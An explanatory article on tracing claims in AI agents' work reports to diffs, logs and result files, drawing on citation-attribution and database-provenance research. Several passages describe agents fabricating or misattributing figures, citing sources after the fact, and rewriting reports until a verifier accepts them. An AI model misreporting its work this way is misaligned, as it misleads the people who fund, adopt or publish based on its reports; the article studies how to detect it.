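# Tracing claims in AI-written reports to code changes, logs and data

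## Claims, artifacts and the links between them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and read the results. When it finishes, it writes its user a work report, a message describing what it did and what resulted. Tracing the claims in a work report means linking each statement to the stored record that supports it, such as a code change or a row of results. The methods come partly from research on whether cited passages support generated sentences, and partly from the version control tools that programmers use. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) defines the related term "data provenance", in words taken from earlier work, as a record of the origins and processing of data. That survey covers tracing a model's output back to its training data. An agent's statement about this morning's test run describes an event too recent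 to be in any training data, so any evidence for it is in the files the run left behind.

Tracing a report's claims to their evidence matters more now that agents run experiments and write up the results. A human analyst can answer questions about her own report. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, yet use the report to decide whether to fund a line of work, adopt a method or publish a result.

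### Five claims about a training change

Suppose that a researcher asks an agent to steady the start of a model's training, and the agent sends back this invented report:

1. Commit 3f9a raised the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps.
2. All 212 tests passed.
3. Mean validation loss over five seeds fell from 2.31 to 2.24.
4. No other file changed.
5. The longer warm-up removed the early loss spikes.

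A commit is a saved state of a project with its own identifier. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) rises to its full value. Validation loss measures error on data the model does not train on, so lower is better. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and averaging over several seeds reduces the effect of a lucky one.

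Each line is one claim, a statement that a reader could check by itself. Agents seldom separate their claims this way. For example, "I raised the warm-up to 2,000 steps and all tests pass" makes two claims, and if the sentence ends with a single link, the reader cannot tell whether the link is meant for both. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) describes the same problem in search engines that write answers with citations, but it scores whole sentences and leaves splitting them into claims to later work.

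The records that could support these claims are artifacts. For claim 1 the artifact is a diff, a listing of the differences between two versions of a file. Git, a widely used version-control program, would print something like this:

```
diff --git a/train.yaml b/train.yaml
index 8c1f0e2..b47d9a3 100644
--- a/train.yaml
+++ b/train.yaml
@@ -40 +40 @@
-warmup_steps: 500
+warmup_steps: 2000
```

The first line of the diff names the file, and the second gives identifiers for its contents before and after the change. The minus sign marks a removed line, the plus sign marks an added line, and the numbers between the at-signs place both at line 40. The artifact for claim 2 is a log, which is a file that a program adds lines to as it runs. A test log would end with a count of passes and failures. A result file holds the values a run computed, usually as a table with one row per run, and it is useful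 only if the rows also record which seed, model and settings produced each value. The diff is enough for claim 1 and the log is enough for claim 2, but claims about a mean, negative claims and causal claims each need several records.

### Locators and versions

An attribution is a recorded link from a claim to the artifact that the writer offers as support. It needs a locator, which gives the exact place in the artifact. If a claim about the warm-up setting cites line 40 of train.yaml and a colleague later adds a one-line comment at the top of the file, the setting moves to line 41. A reader who checks line 40 then finds nothing about the warm-up and cannot tell whether the claim is false or the locator is out of date.

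*Getting permanent links to files*, a help page from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes the common form of this mistake. An ordinary link to a file contains the name of a branch, a line of development that keeps changing, so it opens the newest version on that branch. If the link contains a commit identifier instead, it always opens the same contents, and the user can narrow it to a line or range of lines.

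The identifier itself can be too short. Git names each commit with 40 hexadecimal digits and accepts any leading part that is unique within the repository, the project's store of files and history. Four digits allow 65,536 combinations. In a project with 10,000 other commits, the chance that at least one of them also begins with 3f9a is about 14 per cent, and an abbreviation that is unique today may not be unique next month. According to the Git manual, eight to ten characters are generally more than enough, and in February 2019 no two objects in the Linux kernel, which had over 875,000 commits, shared their first twelve. *Colliding with the SHA prefix of Linux's initial Git commit* describes a commit deliberately made in December 2024 to share its first twelve characters with the first commit in the kernel's Git history, which 590 other commits had cited by those twelve characters. Git then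 returned an error for the short form because it was ambiguous. An agent can avoid this problem with no extra effort by recording all 40 digits.

Logs and result files often lie outside version control, and the next run may overwrite them under the same name. A locator for such a file can use a hash, a string computed from the file's contents. The SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID), which ISO/IEC (2025) published as an international standard, uses a hash so that anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the identifier and check that the copy is intact, without asking a central registry. SWHID's *Qualified identifiers*, the part of the specification on addresses inside a file, adds a line range such as "lines=9-15", or a byte range for files in which line numbers mean nothing. Its example points to a function once hosted on gitorious.org. That site closed in 2015 and the web address no longer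 works, but the identifier still picks out the same seven lines in any surviving copy. Somebody still has to keep a copy, because a hash does not preserve the file.

### When an artifact supports a claim

A locator can work even if the record it points to doesn't support the claim. Liu and colleagues checked for support with a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). In its simple form, the test takes a statement *s*, the time when someone makes it, and a set *P* of passages or other parts of a body of sources. The system that produced *s* must also supply *P*. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

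The statement has to make sense on its own. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a system that replies "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison. Nobody can judge that reply alone because "he" could be anyone and the age has no date. Restated using the conversation, it becomes the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his birth in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968 supports this claim without stating his age at the time, because the test lets the hearer reason from the source. A sentence fails the test if it is too unclear to restate.

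"All 212 tests passed" needs the same treatment, because it omits when the tests ran and on which version of the code. The restated claim is that all 212 tests passed at commit 3f9a. A log from the evening before the change does not support it, even if the count is identical. Rashkin and colleagues also told their annotators to be strict and to count a statement as not fully attributable if it alters a slight detail of the source or omits important context. They applied this test to tables with their titles and headings as well as to prose, and a result file is much like such a table.

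The generic hearer is harder to apply to diffs and logs, because most of them call for expert knowledge, and the annotators could set aside any item whose source did. For code, the hearer has to be someone who reads code, so the person who relies on a work report may be unable to apply the test. Simple arithmetic also depends on assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which the source lists three films with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes in total. They note that the hearer must know which films make up the trilogy and assume the theatrical edition throughout. The mean in claim 3 depends on similar unstated assumptions, for instance that all the runs used the same validation data.

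### Citation recall and precision

Once someone has judged each link, two proportions describe the report as a whole. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Suppose the agent attached six links to its five claims:

| Claim | Artifacts the agent cites | Support |
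|---|---|---|
| 1. Warm-up raised | Diff of 3f9a | Full |
| 2. Tests passed | Test log at 3f9a; diff of 3f9a | Full; none |
| 3. Mean loss fell | Results before the change; results after it | Partial; partial (full together) |
| 4. No other file changed | None | None |
| 5. Spikes removed | Loss curves after the change | Partial |

The citations fully support claims 1, 2 and 3, so recall is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. The diff under claim 1 and the log under claim 2 count towards precision. Both result files under claim 3 also count, because Liu and colleagues credit a partial citation when the citations together fully support the claim and no single one does so alone. The other two citations do not count, because the diff under claim 2 is irrelevant to whether tests passed and the curves under claim 5 show nothing about the runs before the change. Precision is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67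 per cent. The harmonic mean of recall and precision, which Liu and colleagues call citation F1, is 0.63.

Precision and recall are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. An agent that attached every file in the repository to every claim could reach high recall with very low precision. An agent that cited only the diff for claim 1 would have perfect precision and a recall of 20 per cent. Neither measure accounts for which claims matter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows an answer about a novel in which five citation markers are attached to words that repeat the question, while the fact the user asked for, that a character spends three months in a coma, has none.

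Human judgement of every link is slow, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses a verifier, a model that checks whether a source supports a claim. The function φ(*C*, *s*) is 1 when the verifier finds that the cited passages *C*, joined together, entail the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. A statement with at least one citation has a recall of φ(*C*, *s*), and the text's recall is the average over its statements. A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ is still 1 for the remaining citations. A citation counts towards precision if it is not irrelevant and its statement has a recall of 1.

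This procedure also gives four out of six for the table above. It differs from the human rule when files overlap. For example, if the agent cites a second copy of the later results for claim 3, the claim is still supported after either copy is removed, so the procedure marks both as irrelevant even though the claim needs one of them. Liu and colleagues' rule would credit all three files.

Whether citations are scored by sentence or by claim affects the count as well. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims where one citation supports both and another supports only one. Scoring by sentence treats the narrower citation as redundant, while scoring by claim accepts it as a reasonable source for the part it covers. Scoring by claim is better for work reports because the narrower source is often more direct. For example, a diff shows the new warm-up value itself, while a summary file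 covering both the change and the tests only repeats it.

### True, reachable, supporting, used

People who call a report "well sourced" may mean any of four things: that its claims are true, that its links open the artifacts they name, that those artifacts support the claims, or that the model used those artifacts when it wrote the report. A report can easily have some of these properties and lack others.

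A link that fails to resolve is the easiest fault to notice, and Wallat and colleagues say the same about references to documents that do not exist. The claim beside a dead link may still be true. For example, the identifier 3f9a could have become ambiguous even though the warm-up change is in the project's history exactly as the agent described it.

A link can also open the right file but lead to a record that does not support the claim. Suppose 2.24 does appear in the agent's results, but as the loss of a run with a different batch size. This is misattribution, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish from fabrication, where no run produced the number. A program that searches the files for the reported value will catch a fabricated number but miss a misattributed one, because the misattributed number is in the files. To catch misattribution, the reader needs to know which run the number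 came from.

A claim can be supported by its citations and still be false. Suppose the evaluation script scored the training data by mistake. The result files would still contain the figures behind 2.31 and 2.24, so the citations for claim 3 would pass the AIS test, even though the validation loss may not have fallen. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded factuality from AIS and left the quality of sources to other measures. A claim can be attributable to either a log that the test program wrote or a summary that the agent wrote, but the log is better evidence.

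Whether the model used the artifact is the hardest of the four to observe. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Their example is a question about the capital of Germany, with one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's night-life. The model may take the answer from the first document, or it may answer from memory and then cite that document because it agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. If the model instead cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both wrong and unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also describe how a system can give a right answer and cite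 a source it did not use.

An agent could do the same with claim 2, writing that all tests passed because such reports usually end that way and linking the log afterwards. Wallat and colleagues propose a check that also applies here. Altering the relevant information in the source should change either the statement or the way the model arrives at it. Someone could edit the log to show 211 passes and one failure, then have the model write the report again. If it still reports 212 passes with a link to the log, the figure did not come from the log. An agent could also cite a source that shaped a claim but does not support it. For example, it might read a plan to use 2,000 warm-up steps, report the change as done and cite the plan, which is no evidence that the commit exists.

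Whether the model relied on the file it links to matters more when nobody checks the link. Wallat and colleagues argue from law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that simple checks of support may fail and the reader needs to know how the model reached its answer. But a reader who opens the log and finds 212 passes at the right commit can confirm claim 2 regardless of what the model relied on. A reader who doesn't open the files, and takes links as a sign of careful work, can't distinguish a link the model added afterwards from one to a file it worked from.

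## What must be recorded for totals, inferences and negative statements

No single line in any artifact contains claim 3, 4 or 5 of the warm-up report. A program has to compute the mean. The claim that no other file changed depends on the absence of entries, and the claim about loss spikes adds a judgement about cause to what is in the logs.

Database researchers have studied the similar problem of finding the stored records that a query's result depends on. A query is an exact request to a database, such as "the losses of all runs at commit 3f9a". An analysis script that filters and averages a result file performs the same kinds of operations, so the theory applies to any claim that a script computed. It applies less well to a claim that a model wrote after reading a few files, because nobody can inspect how the model used those files the way they can inspect a query.

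### Where a value came from and why it is there

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguish two kinds of provenance. Where-provenance is the location in the source from which a program extracted a value. Why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on the value being in the result at all. Suppose that the agent keeps losses in one file and settings in another:

| Row | File | Contents |
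|---|---|---|
| *a* | results.csv | run 17, validation loss 2.24 |
| *b* | runs.csv | run 17, commit 3f9a |

A query for the losses at commit 3f9a matches the two rows by run number and returns 2.24. The where-provenance of that figure is the loss column of row *a*. Its why-provenance is both rows, because only row *b* connects run 17 with the commit. An agent that links the figure only to row *a* correctly shows where the number is stored but omits the evidence that it belongs to this experiment. If row *b* listed a different commit, the figure would be attributed to the wrong one.

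*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of the field, defines a witness as a set of records sufficient to ensure that a given row appears in a query's result. In its example, a travel site lists one agency, BayTours, with two boat tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns BayTours and its telephone number. The agency's row together with either tour's row is a witness, so there are two witnesses of two rows each. Lineage, an earlier notion, puts all three rows in one set, which doesn't show that the answer would stay the same if one of the tours were removed. A sentence in a work report followed by three links has the same ambiguity, because the reader can't tell whether the claim needs all three files or any one of them.

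### Joint and alternative evidence

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses this difference in algebra. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey most of the usual laws but need not allow subtraction. Each row gets a letter. Multiplication joins rows that the query uses together, and addition joins alternatives. The loss of 2.24 at commit 3f9a has the provenance *ab*. If the agent also reports that at least one run finished, and rows *c* and *d* each record a finished run, that claim has the provenance *c* + *d*. To test how wrong records affect a claim, a reader sets the letters of the wrong records to 0 and the others to 1. The product *ab* becomes 0 if either row is wrong, while *c* + *d* becomes 0 only if both are.

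How-provenance, a term from Green and colleagues, records how a query combined rows to produce a result. In their example, two results draw on the same rows, *r* and *s*. The first has the provenance 2*s*² + *rs*, which means the query can derive it in three ways. Two use *s* twice, and the third uses both rows. The second result has the provenance 2*r*² + *rs*. A plain list of contributing rows would be the same for both results. But if row *r* is discredited, the first result can still be derived from *s* alone, while the second can no longer be derived at all.

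Provenance also depends on how a query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows, although one needlessly reads the table a second time. The second read adds an extra witness, made up of the row itself and an unrelated row. The minimal witnesses, those from which no row can be removed, are the same for both queries. Two analysis scripts can therefore produce the same number with different records of evidence, so a locator for a script should specify its version, just as a locator for data does.

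### The mean over five seeds

Labels on rows are not enough for totals, averages or extremes. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) proves this with two rows that hold the values 10 and 20. The maximum is 10 only if the row holding 20 is absent. A label built from additions and multiplications can't go from true to false when a row is added, so no such label on the answer "10" is right both with and without that row.

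Their solution attaches provenance to each value that goes into the total. Suppose two employees in a department earn 20 and 10, and their rows carry the labels *r*₁ and *r*₂. The department's total is *r*₁⊗20 + *r*₂⊗10, where the sign ⊗ ties a label to a value. With both labels set to 1, the total is 30. Setting *r*₁ to 0 removes the first row and leaves 10. Listing the total for every possible set of remaining rows would take seven lines for three salaries and could take over a billion for thirty, whereas the expression has one term per row.

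An average of averages generally differs from the average of all the values, so Amsterdamer and colleagues build an average from a sum and a count. For the five runs after the warm-up change, with labels *a*₁ to *a*₅, these are:

sum = *a*₁⊗2.22 + *a*₂⊗2.26 + *a*₃⊗2.23 + *a*₄⊗2.25 + *a*₅⊗2.24

count = *a*₁⊗1 + *a*₂⊗1 + *a*₃⊗1 + *a*₄⊗1 + *a*₅⊗1

With every label at 1, the mean loss is 11.55 / 5 = 2.31 before the change and 11.20 / 5 = 2.24 after it. Setting *a*₁ to 0 removes the first seed from both groups, and the mean after the change becomes 8.98 / 4 = 2.245. The table shows the effect of dropping each seed from both groups.

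| Seed dropped | Its loss before | Its loss after | Mean before, without it | Mean after, without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.3100 | 2.2400 | 0.0700 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 2.3125 | 2.2450 | 0.0675 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 2.3050 | 2.2350 | 0.0700 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 2.3150 | 2.2425 | 0.0725 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.25 | 2.3075 | 2.2375 | 0.0700 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 2.3100 | 2.2400 | 0.0700 |

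The result does not depend on any single seed. No selection from these ten runs could reverse it, because the lowest loss before the change (2.29) is above the highest loss after it (2.26). *A Formal Approach to Finding Explanations for Database Queries* (Roy and Suciu) uses the same kind of intervention to explain surprising query results, by searching for records whose removal significantly affects the answer.

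Dropping seed 5 doesn't change either mean, so a reader who recomputes 2.31 and 2.24 can't tell whether the agent averaged five seeds or four. If it averaged four, the words "over five seeds" would be false even though both means are right.

The ten records are also insufficient without the rule that selected them. Suppose that the agent ran seven seeds, and that seeds 6 and 7 gave 2.30 and 2.32 before the change and 2.31 and 2.35 after it. Over all seven the mean falls from 2.31 to 2.27, a little over half the reported improvement. The ten cited rows are the same either way. A record that supports claim 3 would look something like this:

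```
input    results.csv (identified by its hash), 14 rows
rule     seed in 1..5, step = 20000, status = complete
before   parent of commit 3f9a: 5 rows
after    commit 3f9a: 5 rows
formula  sum(loss) / count(loss), rounded to two decimals
output   2.31; 2.24
```

From this the reader can see that the file has four more rows than the mean uses, and which condition excluded them.

A common format for such records is PROV, a family of standards that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. Its basic elements are entities (such as files), activities (such as one run of a script) and agents (the people or programs responsible), connected by named relations. For example, a record can show that a run used results.csv and generated a summary file. Whoever writes the record chooses the level of detail. If the entities are whole files, the record links the summary to the results without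 identifying the ten rows, and a reader still has to check the script to find the selection rule.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores citations with the removal test of Gao and colleagues. That test can credit all ten rows used to calculate the mean if the verifier detects that seed 5 affects the count. According to the paper, its entailment decisions are a model's predictions and were not independently validated. For arithmetic, rerunning the formula is a better check because it takes less than a second and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

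### Negative claims

The mean over seeds 1 to 5 includes a negative claim, that no other completed run meets the selection rule. Evidence for an absence depends on an assumption that Reiter made explicit in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that does not follow from the database counts as false, while under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown. A traveller makes the closed-world assumption when they conclude that Air Canada flight 103 does not fly between Vancouver and Toulouse because the airline's database has no entry for it.

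Reiter gives an example with four teachers, three students and four recorded pairs of who teaches whom. Teachers *c* and *d* have no entry for student B. Under the open-world assumption, the table cannot show who does not teach B, because it contains only positive facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is *c* and *d*. The alternative is to record all eight pairs that do not occur, but in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. Reiter's condition for leaving out the negative facts is total knowledge of the domain. If the school does not know whether teacher *a* teaches student C, the missing entry is not evidence either way.

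Git meets this condition for a limited domain. Each commit identifies the complete contents of the files that Git tracks, so a comparison of two commits finds every tracked file that differs. For claim 4 the evidence is the full listing for commit 3f9a against its parent:

```
git diff --name-status 3f9a^ 3f9a
M       train.yaml
```

The letter M marks a modified file, and the list has no other entries. The range of commits compared also matters. If the agent made four commits, altering a data loader in the second and restoring it in the third, comparing the first state with the last would not reveal the alteration. Neither this comparison nor a listing for a single commit covers untracked files, installed packages or a dataset stored outside the repository. The listing therefore supports the claim "Commit 3f9a changed no other tracked file", but not the broader claim "Nothing else changed".

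Log files are seldom complete records, because they contain only what programmers chose to log. An agent that reports "no errors occurred" should give the search pattern, the files it searched, the time window and the number of matches. It should also state the assumption that an error would have produced a matching line. That assumption fails if the operating system kills the process before it can write, if a worker process logs to another file, or if the code catches an exception and continues without logging it. A simple check is to trigger a known error at the start of the run and confirm that the search finds it. This shows that the search works for at least one kind of error, but not that it works for all of them.

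The claim "All 212 tests passed" depends on what Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls domain closure, the related assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. If the test program failed to load a file of 18 tests, all 212 tests that ran could pass even though the project had 230. Checking the claim requires a list of the tests that should have run, which the test log may not contain.

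Reiter also found that closed-world reasoning can contradict the data it starts from. Suppose a log contains the line "worker 1 or worker 2 failed" and nothing more specific. Neither worker's failure can be inferred from the log, so under the closed-world assumption neither worker failed, which contradicts the line. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a class that includes plain lists of facts and rules with a single conclusion. A table of exit codes with one row per worker is therefore a safer basis for a negative claim than free-text messages.

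A reader may also want to know why an expected record is missing from a result. The explanation is called why-not provenance, and *Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) studies it for database queries. In the example with seven seeds, a reader who wonders why seed 6 is not in the mean can follow its row through the script. The row is in results.csv, comes from the right step and has the status complete, but the condition "seed in 1..5" removes it. If the status condition had removed it, the explanation would have been a crashed run. Because the seed condition removed it, the reader should find out whether the agent chose the range before or after it saw the losses. A record can also be missing from the source data because the agent never started the run or never saved its result.

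### Inferences and the claim about loss spikes

Claim 5, that the longer warm-up removed the early loss spikes, is an inference. To support it, the agent has to list the premises, link each one to an artifact and explain how together they lead to the claim.

| Part of the inference | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Runs with 500 warm-up steps spiked | Their loss curves, and a fixed rule for what counts as a spike |
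| Runs with 2,000 steps did not | Their loss curves, searched with the same rule |
| Nothing else relevant differed | The file listing, package versions, hash of the data, hardware and seeds |
| Joining step | With the other differences excluded, the warm-up accounts for the change |

A log line such as "warm-up complete, no spikes detected" is evidence about the second premise for a single run, but it doesn't show what would have happened with the shorter warm-up. For that, the agent needs a comparison run that uses the code at commit 3f9a with only that setting changed back to 500, and the same seeds and machine. Old runs are a weak substitute if somebody has since updated a library or moved the job to different hardware, and the diff would not show either change.

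One comparison run may still mislead, because spikes vary from run to run. Suppose two of the five runs with the short warm-up spiked and none of the five with the long one did. If the warm-up made no difference and the spikes fell at random among the ten runs, the chance of both falling in the short group would be 10/45, or 22 per cent, which is too high to rule out luck. If all five short runs spiked and none of the long ones did, that chance would be 1 in 252.

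This experiment is still needed despite database work on causes. *WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, by Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, applies a formal definition of causation to query answers and to missing answers. Causes in that setting explain what a query returned. Deleting the row for seed 1 shows how far the reported mean depends on that row, but not how the model would have trained with a different warm-up.

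Recent work on citations by language models has begun to separate inferences from other statements. *GenProve* (2026) requires a tag at the end of every factual sentence that identifies the source document, the sentence within it and one of three relations. "Quotation" means that the answer copies at least some of the source's wording, "compression" means that it condenses the source, and "inference" means that it states something the source only implies. In the warm-up report, a reader who saw the label "inference" on claim 5 would know that opening the loss curves is not enough. The label fits the mean less well, because an average condenses ten rows but also states a number that none of them contains. A tag can list several sources, but it can't show whether the claim needs all of them or only one, and it has no place to record the step that joins them.

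Some sentences in a report are inferred only from earlier ones. *CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for evaluating citations, puts these in a separate class, which includes sentences derived by arithmetic or logic. If the agent adds that "the loss fell by 3 per cent", the sentence follows from claim 3 and from no new file. The natural link is to claim 3, whose own links lead to the data. A reader who finds an error in claim 3 then knows to distrust the later sentence too. *CiteEval* also has a class for sentences that rest only on the model's own knowledge. A remark that longer warm-ups usually stabilise training would belong there, and linking it to this morning's log would suggest support that the log doesn't provide.

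An agent that chooses which premises to list may leave out evidence against the claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a system for examining cited answers. It uses GPT-5.1 to extract, word for word, every passage in a source paper that supports or contradicts a given claim. For claim 5, the equivalent would be to search all the runs with the long warm-up for spikes and cite any runs that spiked alongside those that stayed smooth. The system splits each paper into segments of 8,000 to 10,000 characters to fit the model's limits, which can hide evidence that spans two segments. If one segment holds a loss and another holds the settings of that run, neither may look like evidence by itself. The lower accuracy of interpretive statements in reports by Kosmos, an AI research system, suggests that inferences are also difficult in practice.

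### Whether the records become too large to read

Glavic, Köhler and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Constraint-based Explanations for Answers and Non-Answers*, object that explanations drawn from a database of realistic size can be too large to help the user. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2019), in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance*, illustrate this problem with an analyst at Airbnb who wants to know why a search for rooms in the Queen Anne district of Seattle on 9 November 2016 returned no shared rooms. A complete explanation lists every combination of values that could have produced a shared room in the results and shows where each one fails. There are 2,160 combinations in a sample with six listings and four availability entries, and about 15 trillion in the full dataset.

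Lee and colleagues point out that only the failure of all the combinations together explains the absence. Showing that a particular room was not available for $130 does not rule out that it was available at another price, or that another room was free. They therefore replace sets of combinations with patterns that contain placeholders. One pattern covers every shared room in an apartment in Queen Anne, at any price, that the availability table does not list for that date. It accounts for about 12.8 per cent of the failures in the full dataset. The method draws a random sample of failed combinations instead of generating them all, and it ranks patterns by how much they cover and how informative they are.

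These numbers make the objection look stronger than it is for most work reports. The mean in claim 3 is computed from ten rows. The whole listing for claim 4 is one line, and Reiter proved that closed-world answers can be computed from the stored facts without writing out the negative ones. If a search of a million log lines finds no error, the record consists of the search pattern, the files, the time window, the count of zero and the assumption about logging. The record of an absence becomes enormous only if it lists everything that might have happened.

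Provenance can be recorded while a query runs or computed later on request. Cheney and colleagues call these eager and lazy methods. Eager recording takes extra space or time. Gatterbauer, in *Principles of scalable data management*, cites slides by Tannen that give an overhead of about 30 per cent for ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between organisations. A lazy record for a work report would hold the script, its version, the hashes of its inputs and the reported output, and the reader would run the script again to see the rows.

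An average is easy to recompute, but the training runs behind it are not. Repeating ten training runs may take days, and parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, so the losses may not match to the last digit. It makes sense to store the losses, settings and logs, which are small but slow to reproduce, and to recompute the filters and means on demand.

A summary written by a language model can also lose the link to its sources. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier* distinguishes methods that shorten sources by selecting passages, which can keep each passage's identifier, from methods that rewrite the sources in new words and declare no origin. An agent that condenses a long log by rewriting it this way before drafting its report has only the condensed text to cite. If that text reads "training was stable after the change", the agent must go back to the log to link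 claim 5 to the steps at which the loss did or did not jump.

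## Benchmark tests of models that cite their sources

An agent can link the claim "all 212 tests passed" to the test log as it writes, or another program can look for the log afterwards. Researchers have compared such methods since 2023, mostly on questions answerable from Wikipedia or the open web. The methods' scores give a first idea of how often a model's citations support its claims, but nearly all the sources are prose rather than code, logs or data.

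### Ways to attach a citation

The most direct method is to put numbered sources in the prompt and tell the model to add a source's number in brackets after each sentence that draws on it. For the warm-up report, the sources would be the diff, the test log and the result files. A language model produces these numbers as it does the rest of its text, by repeatedly predicting the next piece, so the method doesn't guarantee that a number matches the file the sentence came from.

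Another method adds citations after the model has written its whole answer. A search program compares each sentence with the stored passages and attaches the closest match. This works on any text, including text written by a person. But the program matches by similarity, so it can attach a source to a false sentence as easily as to a true one.

A third approach measures what the model relied on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes a random selection of the sources, computes how probable the same answer would be given the rest, and repeats this with other selections. Suppose that an agent wrote claim 2 with two sources in its prompt, the test log and an earlier plan that mentioned the tests. The invented results might be:

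| Test log | Plan | Probability of "all 212 tests passed" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.982 | 4 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.953 | 3 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.269 | −1 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.119 | −2 |

A regression then expresses the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as a constant plus a weight for each source that remains. Here the constant is −2, the log's weight is 5 and the plan's weight is 1, so the log gets the citation. Forty sources would allow about a trillion selections, so ContextCite samples a small number of them and uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.

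The weight measures influence, so a misleading plan could have a large weight. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reviews methods that look for a causal link between source and output. It objects that these methods need full access to the model, often take a lot of computation, and can miss finer influences when they delete whole sentences.

Developers can also train a model to cite. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses an automatic pipeline to produce answers about long documents, with citations to individual sentences, and trains smaller models on these answers. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model using scores computed by deleting text. A citation scores well if the answer becomes less probable without the cited sentences and stays about as probable when only those sentences are left. This method needs no human labels, but the score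 again measures how much the cited sentences influence the answer, not whether they support it.

### ALCE and the 2023 audit of search engines

Gao and colleagues compared several of these methods on ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically and reproducibly. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, such as when the United States broke away from England, which could be 1776, when it declared independence, or 1783, when it signed the Treaty of Paris. QAMPARI questions call for lists, such as the films of one actor, and ELI5 questions ask how and why things happen. The sources are 100-word passages, short enough for a person to check, from Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages.

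ALCE scores fluency and correctness as well as citations, because citation scores are easy to inflate. A system that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores but covers little of the answer. The table shows results on ASQA for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

| Method | Correct short answers found (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
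|---|---|---|---|
| Cites while writing, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Same, best of 4 answers by recall | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Cites while writing, 10 summaries | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Searches during writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Answers from memory, second pass cites | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

Adding citations in a second pass worked far worse than citing while writing, although the answers were nearly as good. Gao and colleagues found that the model often wrote correct text that resembled none of the retrieved passages. The model in the last row had never seen those passages, so this result doesn't show that adding links late is always a mistake. An agent that reads its logs, writes its report and then goes back for the line numbers is in a better position.

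Citation recall also depended heavily on the kind of question. When ChatGPT cited while writing, it reached 51.1 per cent on ELI5 but only 20.5 per cent on QAMPARI. GPT-4, given the same five passages, scored 44.0 per cent on ELI5 and 25.9 per cent on QAMPARI.

People judged a sample of the answers to test the automatic scores, and the verifier's judgements matched theirs in 85.1 per cent of cases for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision. The automatic and human scores diverged when the system used the verifier to choose among its answers. Picking the best of four raised automatic recall on the ASQA sample from 75.3 to 83.9 per cent, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7 to 79.3 per cent, roughly half as much. An agent that rewrites its report until a verifier accepts the citations could overstate its accuracy in the same way.

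In the same year, Liu and colleagues audited four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each one 1,450 queries in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators judged the answers. The researchers took some queries from Reddit posts and submitted them as soon as the posts appeared, so that none of the products could copy replies from the original thread. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence beside them.

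In the audit, answers also seemed more useful when their citations were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from a web page makes a citation accurate, but the copied text may not answer the question. A reader who judges answers by how helpful they seem would then trust the ones with less accurate citations.

### Deep-research agents in 2026

Later tests have moved from short answers to long reports. A deep-research agent searches the web many times and writes a report with citations throughout. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested such agents built on 14 different models, using questions from two existing benchmarks.

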